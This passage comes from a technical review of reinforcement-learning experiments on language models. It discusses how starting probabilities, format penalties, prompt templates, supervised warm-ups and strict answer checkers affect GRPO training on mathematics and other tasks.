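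Aphale and Liu attribute the collapse to the loss of variety, which left GRPO without differences to learn from. All-zero groups can explain why the policy recovered so slowly, but they explain the fall less well, since a group without a reward signal does not push the policy towards wrong answers. The accuracies come from 40 test problems rather than the training prompts, so they show only roughly how many training groups scored zero. Still, the partial recovery shows that a policy below the 0.083 threshold is not necessarily stuck there.

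### Changing the starting probability on purpose

Clay and colleagues changed how likely the model was to produce the rewarded behaviour before reinforcement learning began, whereas most of these experiments compare rewards or group sizes. The model's main task was to write one exact string, a version of the "box of chocolates" line from the film *Forrest Gump*. A response containing the string scored between 0.5 and 1, with a deduction for extra text, and any other response scored 0.

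To raise the target's starting probability, they fine-tuned each model on film quotes, 20% of which were the target. The other quotes were included to keep the model from forgetting everything else. They also trained the model to make the target less likely, after which it appeared in 0.00% of 10,000 samples.

All four models with a raised probability learned the task. The weakest, Qwen2-1.5B, went from 8.0% to 92.5%. All four with a lowered probability stayed at 0.00%. The unmodified models fell in between. The table shows how often they produced the string, in percent. The last column is for a reward based on edit distance, which gives partial credit for similar text:

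| Unmodified model | Before training | After the exact-match reward | After the edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the exact-match reward, Qwen2-7B showed no visible progress for about 40 steps, then quickly reached almost perfect performance. A run stopped at step 30 would have looked like a failure. With groups of eight responses, a 3.52% starting probability of reward would leave about 75% of groups with no rewarded response, and a 0.48% probability would leave 96%.

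Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" with this reward, but it reached 10.0% in their results, about twenty times its starting rate. With more training, it might have improved as Qwen2-7B did. Qwen2-1.5B failed more clearly, rising only from 0.31% to 0.71%. Model size does not explain the pattern, because the one model that never produced the string was the largest.

The edit-distance reward counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the target. It divides that count by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. Two wrong responses usually get different scores, so the policy can learn from a group of responses even when none of them is correct. Training with this reward brought Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%, but the reward gives a near miss almost as high a score as the exact string. Among the versions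 of Qwen3-1.7B with a raised starting probability, the one trained on edit distance produced the exact string less often than the one trained on exact match.

Clay and colleagues repeated the test with a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this one problem and measured its success in 128 attempts:

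| Starting version | Before training | After the answer-only reward | After the step-by-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised probability | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Lowered probability | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For the step-by-step reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked whether the response had reached each of five milestones, such as finding the correct relationships between x and y. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, in order. The right answer earned 1. An answer of 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. The reward subtracted 0.3 for repeating the same reasoning without progress and 0.5 for not putting the final answer in a box.

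The unmodified model started at 3.92% on the AIME problem, slightly above the 3.52% from which Qwen2-7B mastered the film quote, yet it stalled near 10% with the answer-only reward. So there is no single starting probability above which training works. One likely reason for the difference is that every success on the quote contains the same short string, while correct solutions to the AIME problem are long and varied, so the reward also reinforces much incidental text. A box is similar to the quote in this respect, so a policy that occasionally uses one has a better chance of learning to do so reliably than the AIME result alone would suggest.

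The step-by-step reward made a large difference, but Clay and colleagues based it on the solution to one known problem and the most likely mistake in solving it, and they tested the model on that same problem. This result shows that partial credit can help training make progress, but it doesn't show that a developer could write such a reward for thousands of problems.

They also conclude that graded rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. However, the versions that succeeded started out producing the target 0.48% and 3.92% of the time, and no version that started at 0.00% ever produced it. The AIME model with a lowered probability did learn something from the step-by-step reward. Its average score rose to about 0.6, which is what a response gets for reaching all five milestones without the right answer, or for answering 118.

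## Format penalties on base models that follow instructions poorly

A strict reward usually gives an unboxed answer zero points, but it can also subtract points. In March 2025, Zeng and colleagues compared a reward that included such a penalty with one based only on correctness. The runs with the penalty went badly, and the researchers left format out of the reward in their main experiments.

Format rewards were common at the time. *DeepSeek-R1* had added one to its accuracy reward, with equal weight. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that work, lists the rewards of 15 other projects. Five of the six that began with a model already trained with supervision rewarded format, compared with three of the nine that began with a base model. A format reward does not always ruin a run that starts from a base model. One of those three was an earlier run by Zeng's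 group on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *SimpleRL* (2025), a set of slides by Zeng, Huang and colleagues, reports that the model's average on five benchmarks rose from 30.2 to 48.8 in that run.

### What happened with the penalty

Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train on about 8,000 problems per run from GSM8K and MATH. In their standard setup, they sampled eight rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens for each of 1,024 prompts. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. The other gave −1 to any response that lacked the required format, such as a box around the final answer.

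With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer but its accuracy did not improve, and the run eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format at first, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues argue that the penalty punished many correct attempts, so training pushed Llama towards the format without teaching it to answer correctly. They recommend keeping answers checkable but otherwise leaving the model free to explore.

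The evidence is one comparison on two models, presented as training curves without final scores. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the second reward both requires the format and penalises answers that break it. A third run that gave unboxed answers a reward of 0 would have separated these effects. It is also unclear which prompt the penalised run used. In the main experiments, Llama's prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. If the penalised run used the same prompt, the model lost points for not following a format that the prompt hadn't requested.

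Length can also grow while accuracy stays flat when there is no format penalty. Zeng and colleagues saw this when they trained Mistral-7B on hard problems with the correctness-only reward, and when they gave Mistral-Small-24B only one or four rollouts per prompt. Llama's curves may therefore show what happens when a weak policy rarely earns a positive reward, whatever the reason.

### Why −1 differs from 0

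Consider a group of four rollouts in which the only correct answer has no box. One wrong answer also has no box, and two wrong answers have one. The table gives each rollout's reward, with its advantage in brackets:

| Rollout | Correctness only | 0 without a box | −1 without a box | Subtract 0.5 without a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (0) | −1 (−1) | 0.5 (+1.41) |
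| Wrong, no box | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) | −1 (−1) | −0.5 (−1.41) |
| Wrong, in a box | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) | 0 (+1) | 0 (0) |
| Wrong, in a box | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) | 0 (+1) | 0 (0) |

If a missing box earns 0, the policy learns nothing from this group. If it earns −1, the update makes the correct solution less likely and both boxed wrong answers more likely.

Zeng and colleagues don't say what reward a boxed wrong answer earned in the penalised runs. The table uses 0, the reward for a wrong answer in their other runs. Any other value above −1 would give the same advantages, because the group would still contain only two reward values and GRPO rescales the gap between them, as it does with a small format bonus.

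Because of the same rescaling, giving unboxed responses −1 often has the same effect as giving them 0. If every boxed answer in a group is correct, the group again has only two reward values, and its advantages are the same with or without the penalty. The penalty changes the advantages only in groups that contain both boxed wrong answers and unboxed responses.

Such groups are common when a policy rarely uses the box. The earlier policy solves 40% of its problems and boxes 2% of its answers, right or wrong. About 6% of its groups of eight contain a correct boxed answer, and in another 9% the only boxed answers are wrong. Under a strict reward without a penalty, this second set of groups provides no training signal. With the penalty, a lone boxed wrong answer is reinforced as strongly as a lone boxed correct one. The penalty therefore more than doubles the number of groups that train the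 policy to use the box, but most of them also reinforce wrong mathematics.

In principle, this phase should end once the policy boxes nearly all its answers, because the penalty then seldom applies and the reward mostly separates right answers from wrong ones. Llama did not reach that point. Its responses may have grown longer because a longer text has more chances to contain a box, but nobody has tested this explanation.

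Qwen's decline needs a different explanation, because it could already follow the format. Suppose that four of its eight rollouts are correct and boxed, three are wrong and boxed, and one runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer. With the correctness-only reward, the unfinished rollout and the wrong ones all have an advantage of −1. With the penalty, the unfinished rollout gets −1.98 and the wrong ones only −0.54, so a short wrong answer scores much better than a long attempt that doesn't finish. This would favour shorter reasoning, as happened in Qwen's run, although Zeng and colleagues did not check which responses were penalised. *FrameThinker* (2025), a project on video models, dropped its format reward after seeing a similar shift towards quick guesses.

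A smaller penalty can avoid ranking a correct answer below a wrong one. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts an amount between 0 and 1 for bad formatting, so a correct answer still earns a positive reward. The last column of the table shows the effect of subtracting 0.5. Format errors were so rare in the paper's experiments that the size of the penalty hardly mattered, so they do not test this approach on a model that struggles with the format. Clay and colleagues instead stop the total reward in their step-by-step scheme from falling below 0, so an unboxed response cannot score lower than a boxed one that made no progress.

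### What the correctness-only runs gained

Without a format reward, all ten base models improved. These are some of Zeng and colleagues' scores before and after training, in percent:

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
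| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 40.3 → 55.2 |

Llama's GSM8K score doubled and Mistral-7B's more than tripled. Some of the improvement may come from the models learning to follow format instructions, as in Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs, even though they weren't rewarded for it directly. Zeng and colleagues note that base models often fail to stop after answering, and training can teach them to stop.

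One way to estimate this part is to show the untrained model worked examples in the prompt. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of why Llama and Qwen models respond differently to reinforcement learning, measured Llama-3.1-8B this way. The model scored 55.1% on GSM8K with eight examples and 20.8% on MATH500 with four, compared with the 39.7% and 13.6% that Zeng and colleagues report. Measured from these higher baselines, the trained model's gain shrinks from 39.5 points to 24.1 on GSM8K and from 9.4 points to 2.2 on MATH500. This correction is rough, because the two groups used different evaluation setups and worked examples also demonstrate how to reason. Still, much more of the gain remains on GSM8K than on MATH500. A larger improvement on GSM8K is expected, because Llama was trained on GSM8K problems and the easiest level of MATH.

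Other experiments measure more directly how much of the gain comes from correcting the format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that training on a single problem raised the MATH500 score of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%. Only 8.6 of those 37.6 points were beyond what format correction would give.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two scores during GRPO. The strict score required a correct answer inside a prescribed wrapper, and the lenient score ignored the wrapper. A short run raised the share of wrapped answers from 9.2% to 53.3% and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Another 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. By the end, 98.3% of responses used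 the wrapper and strict accuracy had also reached 40.8%. This eightfold rise in strict accuracy overstates how much the model improved at mathematics.

Du and colleagues also found that training mostly strengthened internal features associated with layout, such as step breaks and the marks around formulas, and with arithmetic operators. When they amplified these features in the untrained model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2% and it wrapped 60.0% of its answers, slightly more than the short training run had achieved. Much of the early gain was therefore possible without training, at least in this small instruction-tuned model.

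There is also evidence that training improves more than format. Zeng and colleagues tested Mistral-Small-24B before and after training, giving it up to 128 attempts at each competition problem and counting how often at least one succeeded. The trained model stayed at least 13 points ahead at every number of attempts. If training had taught only compliance, more attempts should have closed the gap, because a base model that boxes even a few percent of its correct answers would probably box at least one in 128 attempts. Easier problems can give a different result. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after training, and found that the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

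### Weak instruction following or pretraining data

Zeng and colleagues attribute Llama's trouble with the format penalty to its weak instruction following. This is plausible, but scores on IFEval, the instruction test described earlier, support this explanation only weakly. Llama-3.1-8B passes 16.1% of the test and Qwen-2.5-7B passes 21.3%, a small gap for such different outcomes.

The prompts that Zeng and colleagues chose for their main runs match the IFEval scores even less well. A prompt that asked for a boxed answer made some weaker models write large amounts of irrelevant text, so they gave a simpler prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models. DeepSeek-Math-7B did not get the simpler prompt, although it passes only 11.5% of IFEval, less than Llama or Mistral-7B. It had seen far more mathematical text in pretraining and may have been more used to boxed answers.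 A format penalty depends more on a model's familiarity with the required format than on its general ability to follow instructions.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B shows the same distinction in another way. They trained both base models with GRPO on about 8,000 MATH problems, using 16 rollouts per prompt and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", with no request for a boxed answer.

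Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard benchmarks. Llama's scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell. Llama typically began its response with a boxed answer, without being asked for a box or working through the problem first, and then repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

The average length of Llama's correct responses also climbed towards the limit, so the reward must have accepted answers followed by pages of repetition, and so did nothing to discourage the extra text. The training problems may also have been too hard. Wang and colleagues used a set that Zeng and colleagues had built from the upper difficulty levels of MATH. Mistral-7B had collapsed on that set without a format penalty, and Llama-3.2-3B scored only 7.4% on MATH500 before training, even with worked examples.

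To find out whether pretraining was responsible, Wang and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on different texts and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Each version saw 20 billion additional tokens:

- **Mathematical web pages.** A collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains during reinforcement learning. Another, FineMath-4plus, improved the base model almost as much but led to only marginal gains afterwards, and the model again opened with a box and fell into repetition.
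- **Instruction data.** Wang and colleagues replaced 1% of a mixture of web pages and short worked solutions with examples of following instructions. Performance after reinforcement learning improved, and response length grew more smoothly. With long worked solutions in the mixture, the same change helped for a while but did not prevent a later decline.

These results suggest that both causes matter, but that pretraining data matters more. Good mathematical text helped without instruction data, and adding instruction data improved some mixtures further. The difference between the two web collections also suggests that a base model's benchmark score poorly predicts how well it will respond to reinforcement learning.

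After a much longer training programme of 220 billion tokens, a version of Llama-3.2-3B matched Qwen2.5-3B in reinforcement learning. But the first 200 billion tokens had already raised its GSM8K score from 30.5% to 56.0%, so the model had improved at mathematics as well as becoming more familiar with questions and answers. Wang and colleagues list separating the format of such data from its content as future work, so their experiments cannot show how much of Llama's original problem was about format.

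### Evidence from newer base models

No published work from 2026 appears to repeat the −1 penalty on a newer base model. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, training base models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, and its result suggests the opposite of the earlier finding.

Tang and colleagues compared two format rules on the smaller model. The looser rule required only a pair of tags around the reasoning. Under this rule, the model added endless garbled text after its answer, so responses rapidly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The stricter rule also required tags around the answer and an immediate stop after the closing tag, and it gave no credit to responses that broke these requirements. This prevented the runaway growth, and they used it throughout training. The trillion-parameter model reached 84.2% on the 2026 AIME after its first stage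 of reinforcement learning.

Tang and colleagues' stricter reward is similar to Zeng and colleagues' penalty. It gives 0 for a format error, 1 for a well-formatted wrong answer and 2 for a well-formatted correct one. Subtracting 1 from each gives −1, 0 and 1, and this constant shift doesn't change GRPO's advantages. If boxed wrong answers earned 0 in the penalised Llama run, the two rewards rank and weight responses identically. The two projects would then have used the same incentive, yet training collapsed in one and was stable in the other. The comparison cannot identify the cause, because the models differ greatly in size and pretraining, and Tang and colleagues also changed other parts of the algorithm. But it does show that this reward does not always fail on base models.

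Llama-3.1-8B can learn a demanding format. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the same pair that Zeng and colleagues had used. Responses earned a bonus of 1 on top of the task reward if they contained four kinds of tag and a valid confidence score. Format compliance became nearly perfect early in training. The tasks and prompts differed from those of Zeng and colleagues, and with a separate format bonus, a correct answer in the wrong format could still earn the task reward. Llama's earlier collapse therefore looks more like a result of that particular setup than a fixed limit of the model.

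Results from other papers are mixed. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) found that format rewards made no significant difference. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that simple bonuses often worked best and that restrictive rules could speed up collapse. One of its rules, meant to stop the model from adding gibberish, allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer and led to early collapse. Tang and colleagues' rule requiring an immediate stop had the same purpose and was even stricter, yet it stabilised training.

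A format reward can also be too small. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Gemma 4 E2B Instruct needed a large format bonus to reduce the risk of collapse. Its bonus was 5, compared with 0.1 for Qwen 3 4B on the same question set. The experiments also used software to steer Qwen's output towards valid formatting, but the same software made Gemma's formatting worse.

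## Changing the prompt or the starting model instead of the reward

A developer can also keep the strict reward and make the policy more likely to satisfy it by improving the prompt or doing a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning begins. In the formula p = c × f, either method can raise f, the share of responses that follow the format. It can also change c, the share of right answers, sometimes by far more than it changes f.

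### A strict reward that worked

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO. The reward was 1 if the text between a pair of answer tags matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for following the format.

The prompt states the format twice. An opening passage, almost the same as the template from *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an assistant that reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. The user's turn then repeats that the answer must go inside the answer tags and adds that a program will extract it from a box. The prompt ends with the opening reasoning tag, so the model starts its response inside the reasoning section. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of deductive reasoning problems, also found that ending the prompt this way helped models follow the format.

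To the researchers' surprise, the untuned models often followed the format from the start, and compliance rose quickly in early training. It also helped that Hu and colleagues removed problems that a language model never solved in their tests, which raises c, and that each step used 64 responses to each of 128 prompts. With that many responses, even the earlier policy with c = 0.4 and f = 0.02 would earn about 65 rewards per step.

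The strict reward does not seem to have held these models back. The 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B versions reached 31.0%, 58.0% and 81.4% on MATH500, while Zeng and colleagues' correctness-only runs from the same base models reached 34.4%, 59.0% and 78.2%. The projects used different data and algorithms, so the small gaps mean little.

The penalised run on Qwen-2.5-7B, which declined, demanded a format from the same base model as Open-Reasoner-Zero. But Open-Reasoner-Zero gave a badly formatted response 0, the same as a wrong answer, while the penalised run gave it −1. Open-Reasoner-Zero is therefore the closest thing to the run missing from the penalty experiment, although it also differs in its algorithm, its much larger training set and its lack of a KL term. It provides little evidence about Llama, because its main experiments all started from Qwen2.5 models.

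### Worked examples in the prompt

A similar prompt failed on another base model. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Prompt | Well-formed | Correct | Correct among well-formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and a request for a box | 17.4% | 0.23% | 1.3% |
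| Tag template, no examples | 62.6% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Tag template, three worked examples | 94.2% | 18.27% | 19.4% |

With the tag template alone, the model produced the tags in 62.6% of responses but almost never put a correct answer in them. Some responses repeated the question, and others filled the tags with fragments of web code. The 0.08% is a single correct response. A developer who monitored only format compliance would have missed this problem. Adding three worked examples raised compliance by half and accuracy among well-formed responses more than a hundredfold.

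At a success rate of 0.08%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success. If the rate is 18.27% and every problem is equally hard, about 80% of groups should contain at least one. At the start of Hou's two main runs, 72% and 44% of groups did, which is consistent with the effect of mixed difficulty that Nie and colleagues described. Accuracy in these runs rose from 21–23% to 47–50% over 200 steps.

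Hou also trained two runs for 80 steps with a prompt containing only the question and a request for a boxed answer. One reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%. Early on, only about 0.6 of the 256 responses in each batch were correct on average, so what the policy learned first depended on luck. Hou describes the better run as recovering about half of what the worked examples provide, but this compares 8.9% under greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token) with 18.3% under random sampling. The untrained model scored 42.3% with the examples under greedy decoding, so the run recovered about a fifth.

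Worked examples in the prompt don't always get a model to use the required format. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gave the base model Gemma-2-9B three examples, and its accuracy rose by 20 to 54 points depending on the task. But at most 22% of its responses used the numbered steps that the experiment needed. Under a reward that required those steps, most of the newly correct answers would have received no reward.

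Worked examples in the prompt can lower accuracy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.8 on five benchmarks with four worked examples and 38.2 with the question alone.

### Templates that clash with earlier training

Liu and colleagues had shown that the best template depends on the base model, and they then tested how a mismatched template affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under each of three prompt formats with Dr. GRPO, their variant of GRPO. Before training, the model averaged 33.1 with the bare question, 24.2 with Qwen's template and 7.9 with the R1 template.

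With a suitable set of questions, all three versions ended near 40. The R1 run thus gained about 32 points, but 25 of those only restored what the model could do without a template. A paper that reported just this run would make reinforcement learning look several times more powerful than a paper that reported just the run without a template.

The rebuilding also needed a broader set of questions, because under the R1 template, narrow question sets left the model at a lower plateau. Under Qwen's template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier than those in the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the template suits the model, training mainly reinforces reasoning the model already has, and easy problems are enough for that.

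Their reward was fairly flexible, giving 1 to any response that contained the right final answer, but the policy still had to recover from 7.9. A flexible reward can't make up for a prompt that stops the model from finding the right answer, though it can credit right answers that the extractor misses.

Where the prompt asks the model to put its answer can also matter. Qwen Pilot (2026), a research team at Alibaba, trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose usual prompt asks for a last line beginning "Answer:". In its earlier training, the model had learned to put answers in `\boxed{}` instead. Qwen Pilot found that the unfamiliar ending added "syntactic friction", and that reasoning was noticeably more stable when the prompt matched the earlier training.

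Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, put numbers on a similar mismatch, although they tested models without training them. They gave four Qwen3 models MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, and asked for the answer either in a box or after "Answer:". The table gives overall accuracy in percent, with the box column and the last column calculated from their results:

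| Model | Box | "Answer:" | Points lost because the right answer was in a box | Points lost for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7 | 35.6 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 55.2 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1 | 48.5 | 3.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 48.4 | 2.7 | 25.0 |

The smallest model often ignored the instruction and used a box anyway. The largest rarely did, but it lost almost as many points as the 14B model. Sang and colleagues attribute the losses in the last column to worse reasoning. That claim is probably too strong, because the "Answer:" condition also required an exact string match, while the box condition accepted some equivalent notation. Some of the lost points may come from correct answers written in a different notation.

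When the prompt contained no format instruction, scores on MATH-500 stayed within 2.1 points of the box condition. For these models, the easiest fix is to have the extractor read the box they already use.

Some prompt effects are harder to explain. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* found that a prompt with no useful content for the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Developers therefore have to test prompts on the model they are using.

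### Supervised warm-up

If no prompt works, the developer can change the starting model with a supervised warm-up, which first trains it on example responses in the required format. If this raises f from 0.02 to 0.9 for the policy that solves 40% of its problems, p rises from 0.008 to 0.36, and the share of all-zero groups of eight falls from 94% to 3%. Even if poor examples cut c to 0.3, p would still be about 34 times its old value, so the run would start well and any harm would show up only in the final score.

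Some models seem to need a warm-up before reinforcement learning. When *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained Llama-3.2 on an arithmetic card game without one, every reinforcement learning run failed because the model followed instructions too poorly for the program to extract the information needed to compute a reward. Format compliance can also get worse during training. On search tasks, *ACLArena* (2026) found that reinforcement learning without a warm-up lowered the share of validly formatted responses and increased the share cut off by the length limit.

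Other projects use a warm-up even when training is unlikely to stall. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), in which the model writes its own grading criteria before it answers, added one because about 20% of the base model's responses broke the format, and reinforcement learning would otherwise waste steps on compliance. But at f = 0.8 and c = 0.4, only about 5% of groups of eight would score all zeros, compared with 2% at full compliance. That gain is small if the warm-up has drawbacks.

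Zeng and colleagues measured such a drawback on Mistral-Small-24B. They trained it on about 15,000 short worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and started reinforcement learning from the versions saved after 100 and 500 steps. Both versions began well ahead of the base model but levelled off at lower accuracy and with shorter responses than it did, and the 500-step version did worse than the 100-step one. Both versions also checked their work and tried alternative cases less often, as one would expect of a model that had learned to imitate short, direct solutions.

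In a second test, Zeng and colleagues used OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, with 512 examples per step. The table shows the best scores within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, in percent:

| Warm-up steps | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
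| 200 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 | 38.9 |
| 4,000 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

GSM8K hardly moved, while the harder benchmarks fell steeply. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best with no warm-up at all.

The ten-step row doesn't really support that. Its average is only 1.4 points below the top row, and much of that gap comes from the 2024 AIME, where the top row uses a single attempt at each of 30 problems. Using the average over 32 attempts, which Zeng and colleagues report elsewhere, shrinks the gap to about 0.8 points. The clear damage begins between 10 and 20 steps, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

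Mistral-Small-24B also did not need a warm-up, since it improved steadily from the base version. The experiment shows the harm a warm-up can do when training has not stalled. For a policy that would otherwise earn no reward, even the 4,000-step result might be an improvement.

### How short a warm-up can be

Most later work on other tasks also found that long warm-ups hurt. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate software screens and got higher rewards when reinforcement learning began from early supervised checkpoints. *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematics for wireless signals, found that starting from the final checkpoint led to noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), on finding security flaws in code, the gain from GRPO shrank with more supervised epochs and eventually became negative.

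All three blame a loss of variety, as Aphale and Liu did for their collapsed coding run. The supervised score is therefore a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint.

A warm-up can also be too short. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) compared three ways of representing the steps taken so far in a problem. When reinforcement learning started after 21% of the planned supervised training, the reward stayed at zero throughout for all three. When it started after 43%, two of the three began to improve. It isn't clear whether the models at 21% hadn't learned the format or lacked the skill to solve the problems.

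The harm from a longer warm-up also depends on the training that follows it. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) followed its warm-up with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides the student on the student's own responses. Peak accuracy was 30.9% with 25 warm-up steps, 35.1% with 75 and 35.2% with 348, so extending the warm-up beyond 75 steps added little but did no harm. This may be because distillation, unlike GRPO, doesn't rely on a mix of rewarded and unrewarded responses.

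Some evidence suggests that a supervised warm-up doesn't have to limit what later reinforcement learning can achieve either. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the model averaged 55.6 on mathematics benchmarks, 2.4 points above the best method that mixed imitation and reinforcement, and 500 steps added another 1.4 points. That margin doesn't show whether the warm-up does worse than starting from the base model, but it fits poorly with the idea that supervised training always harms later reinforcement learning.

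*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) added a supervised stage, which it calls a "format warm start", because the base model did not reliably produce the required tags. The model trained on complete reasoning traces and reference answers, so it learned their content and style as well as the format. *Think-with-Rubrics* likewise trained on whole responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model.

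A cleaner test would use the policy's own correct solutions and change only the ending, for example by adding a box to "so the total is 42 dollars". The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that train on a model's own correct responses to avoid damaging its existing abilities. It also covers changes to the training loss that leave some probability on alternative tokens, so that the model keeps exploring later. No published experiment appears to repeat Zeng and colleagues' comparison with this kind of warm-up, so it is still only a reasonable guess that it would avoid the drawback.

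Even a successful format warm-up may not affect the model's answers to every kind of prompt. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a model on math solutions with boxed answers, and the model usually did not box its answers to other questions. It boxed them much more often when each training response began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}". If a training set mixes math with other subjects, a warm-up on math examples alone could therefore leave f near zero on the other subjects.

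### Choosing between prompt, warm-up and flexible reward

| Change | What it costs | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some test samples, and longer inputs if it includes examples | The model can already answer in the required format if asked suitably | The wording is unfamiliar, or the model copies the tags without solving the problem |
| Warm-up | Example responses, an extra training stage and perhaps a lower ceiling | The examples show reasoning worth imitating | It is too short to produce any reward, or so long that responses lose their variety |
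| Flexible reward | Work on the extractor, and checks for wrong answers that it accepts | The right answers are already there and a program can find them | The model is not answering, or it learns to exploit the looser check |

Changing the prompt is the easiest option to test, since a few hundred sampled responses show whether it raises the reward rate. If the finished model must put its answers in a box, changing the prompt or adding a warm-up is also better than switching to a flexible reward in one respect, because only the strict reward reinforces the box.

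A flexible reward helps immediately when the model gives correct answers in the wrong place, and it doesn't risk harming the model's reasoning before training starts. It would have done almost nothing for OLMo-2-1B under the bare tag template, because the model gave almost no correct answers.

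## Correct answers rejected because they are written differently

Even if a policy boxes every answer, it gets no reward for a correct answer that the checker doesn't recognise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that rule-based checkers, which compare answers using hand-written rules, may reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 180 minutes for 3 hours and 0.5π for 90°.

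Longer answers can be written differently in more ways. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that the algebra package SymPy did not match −4in with −4ni. The symbols were in a different order, and the reference answer set the i in upright type. SymPy also failed to match two versions of the same infinite product, partly because the index was n in one and m in the other.

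These errors are harder to prevent than a missing box. A prompt can specify where the model should put its answer, but it usually doesn't specify whether the reference answer is in hours or minutes.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

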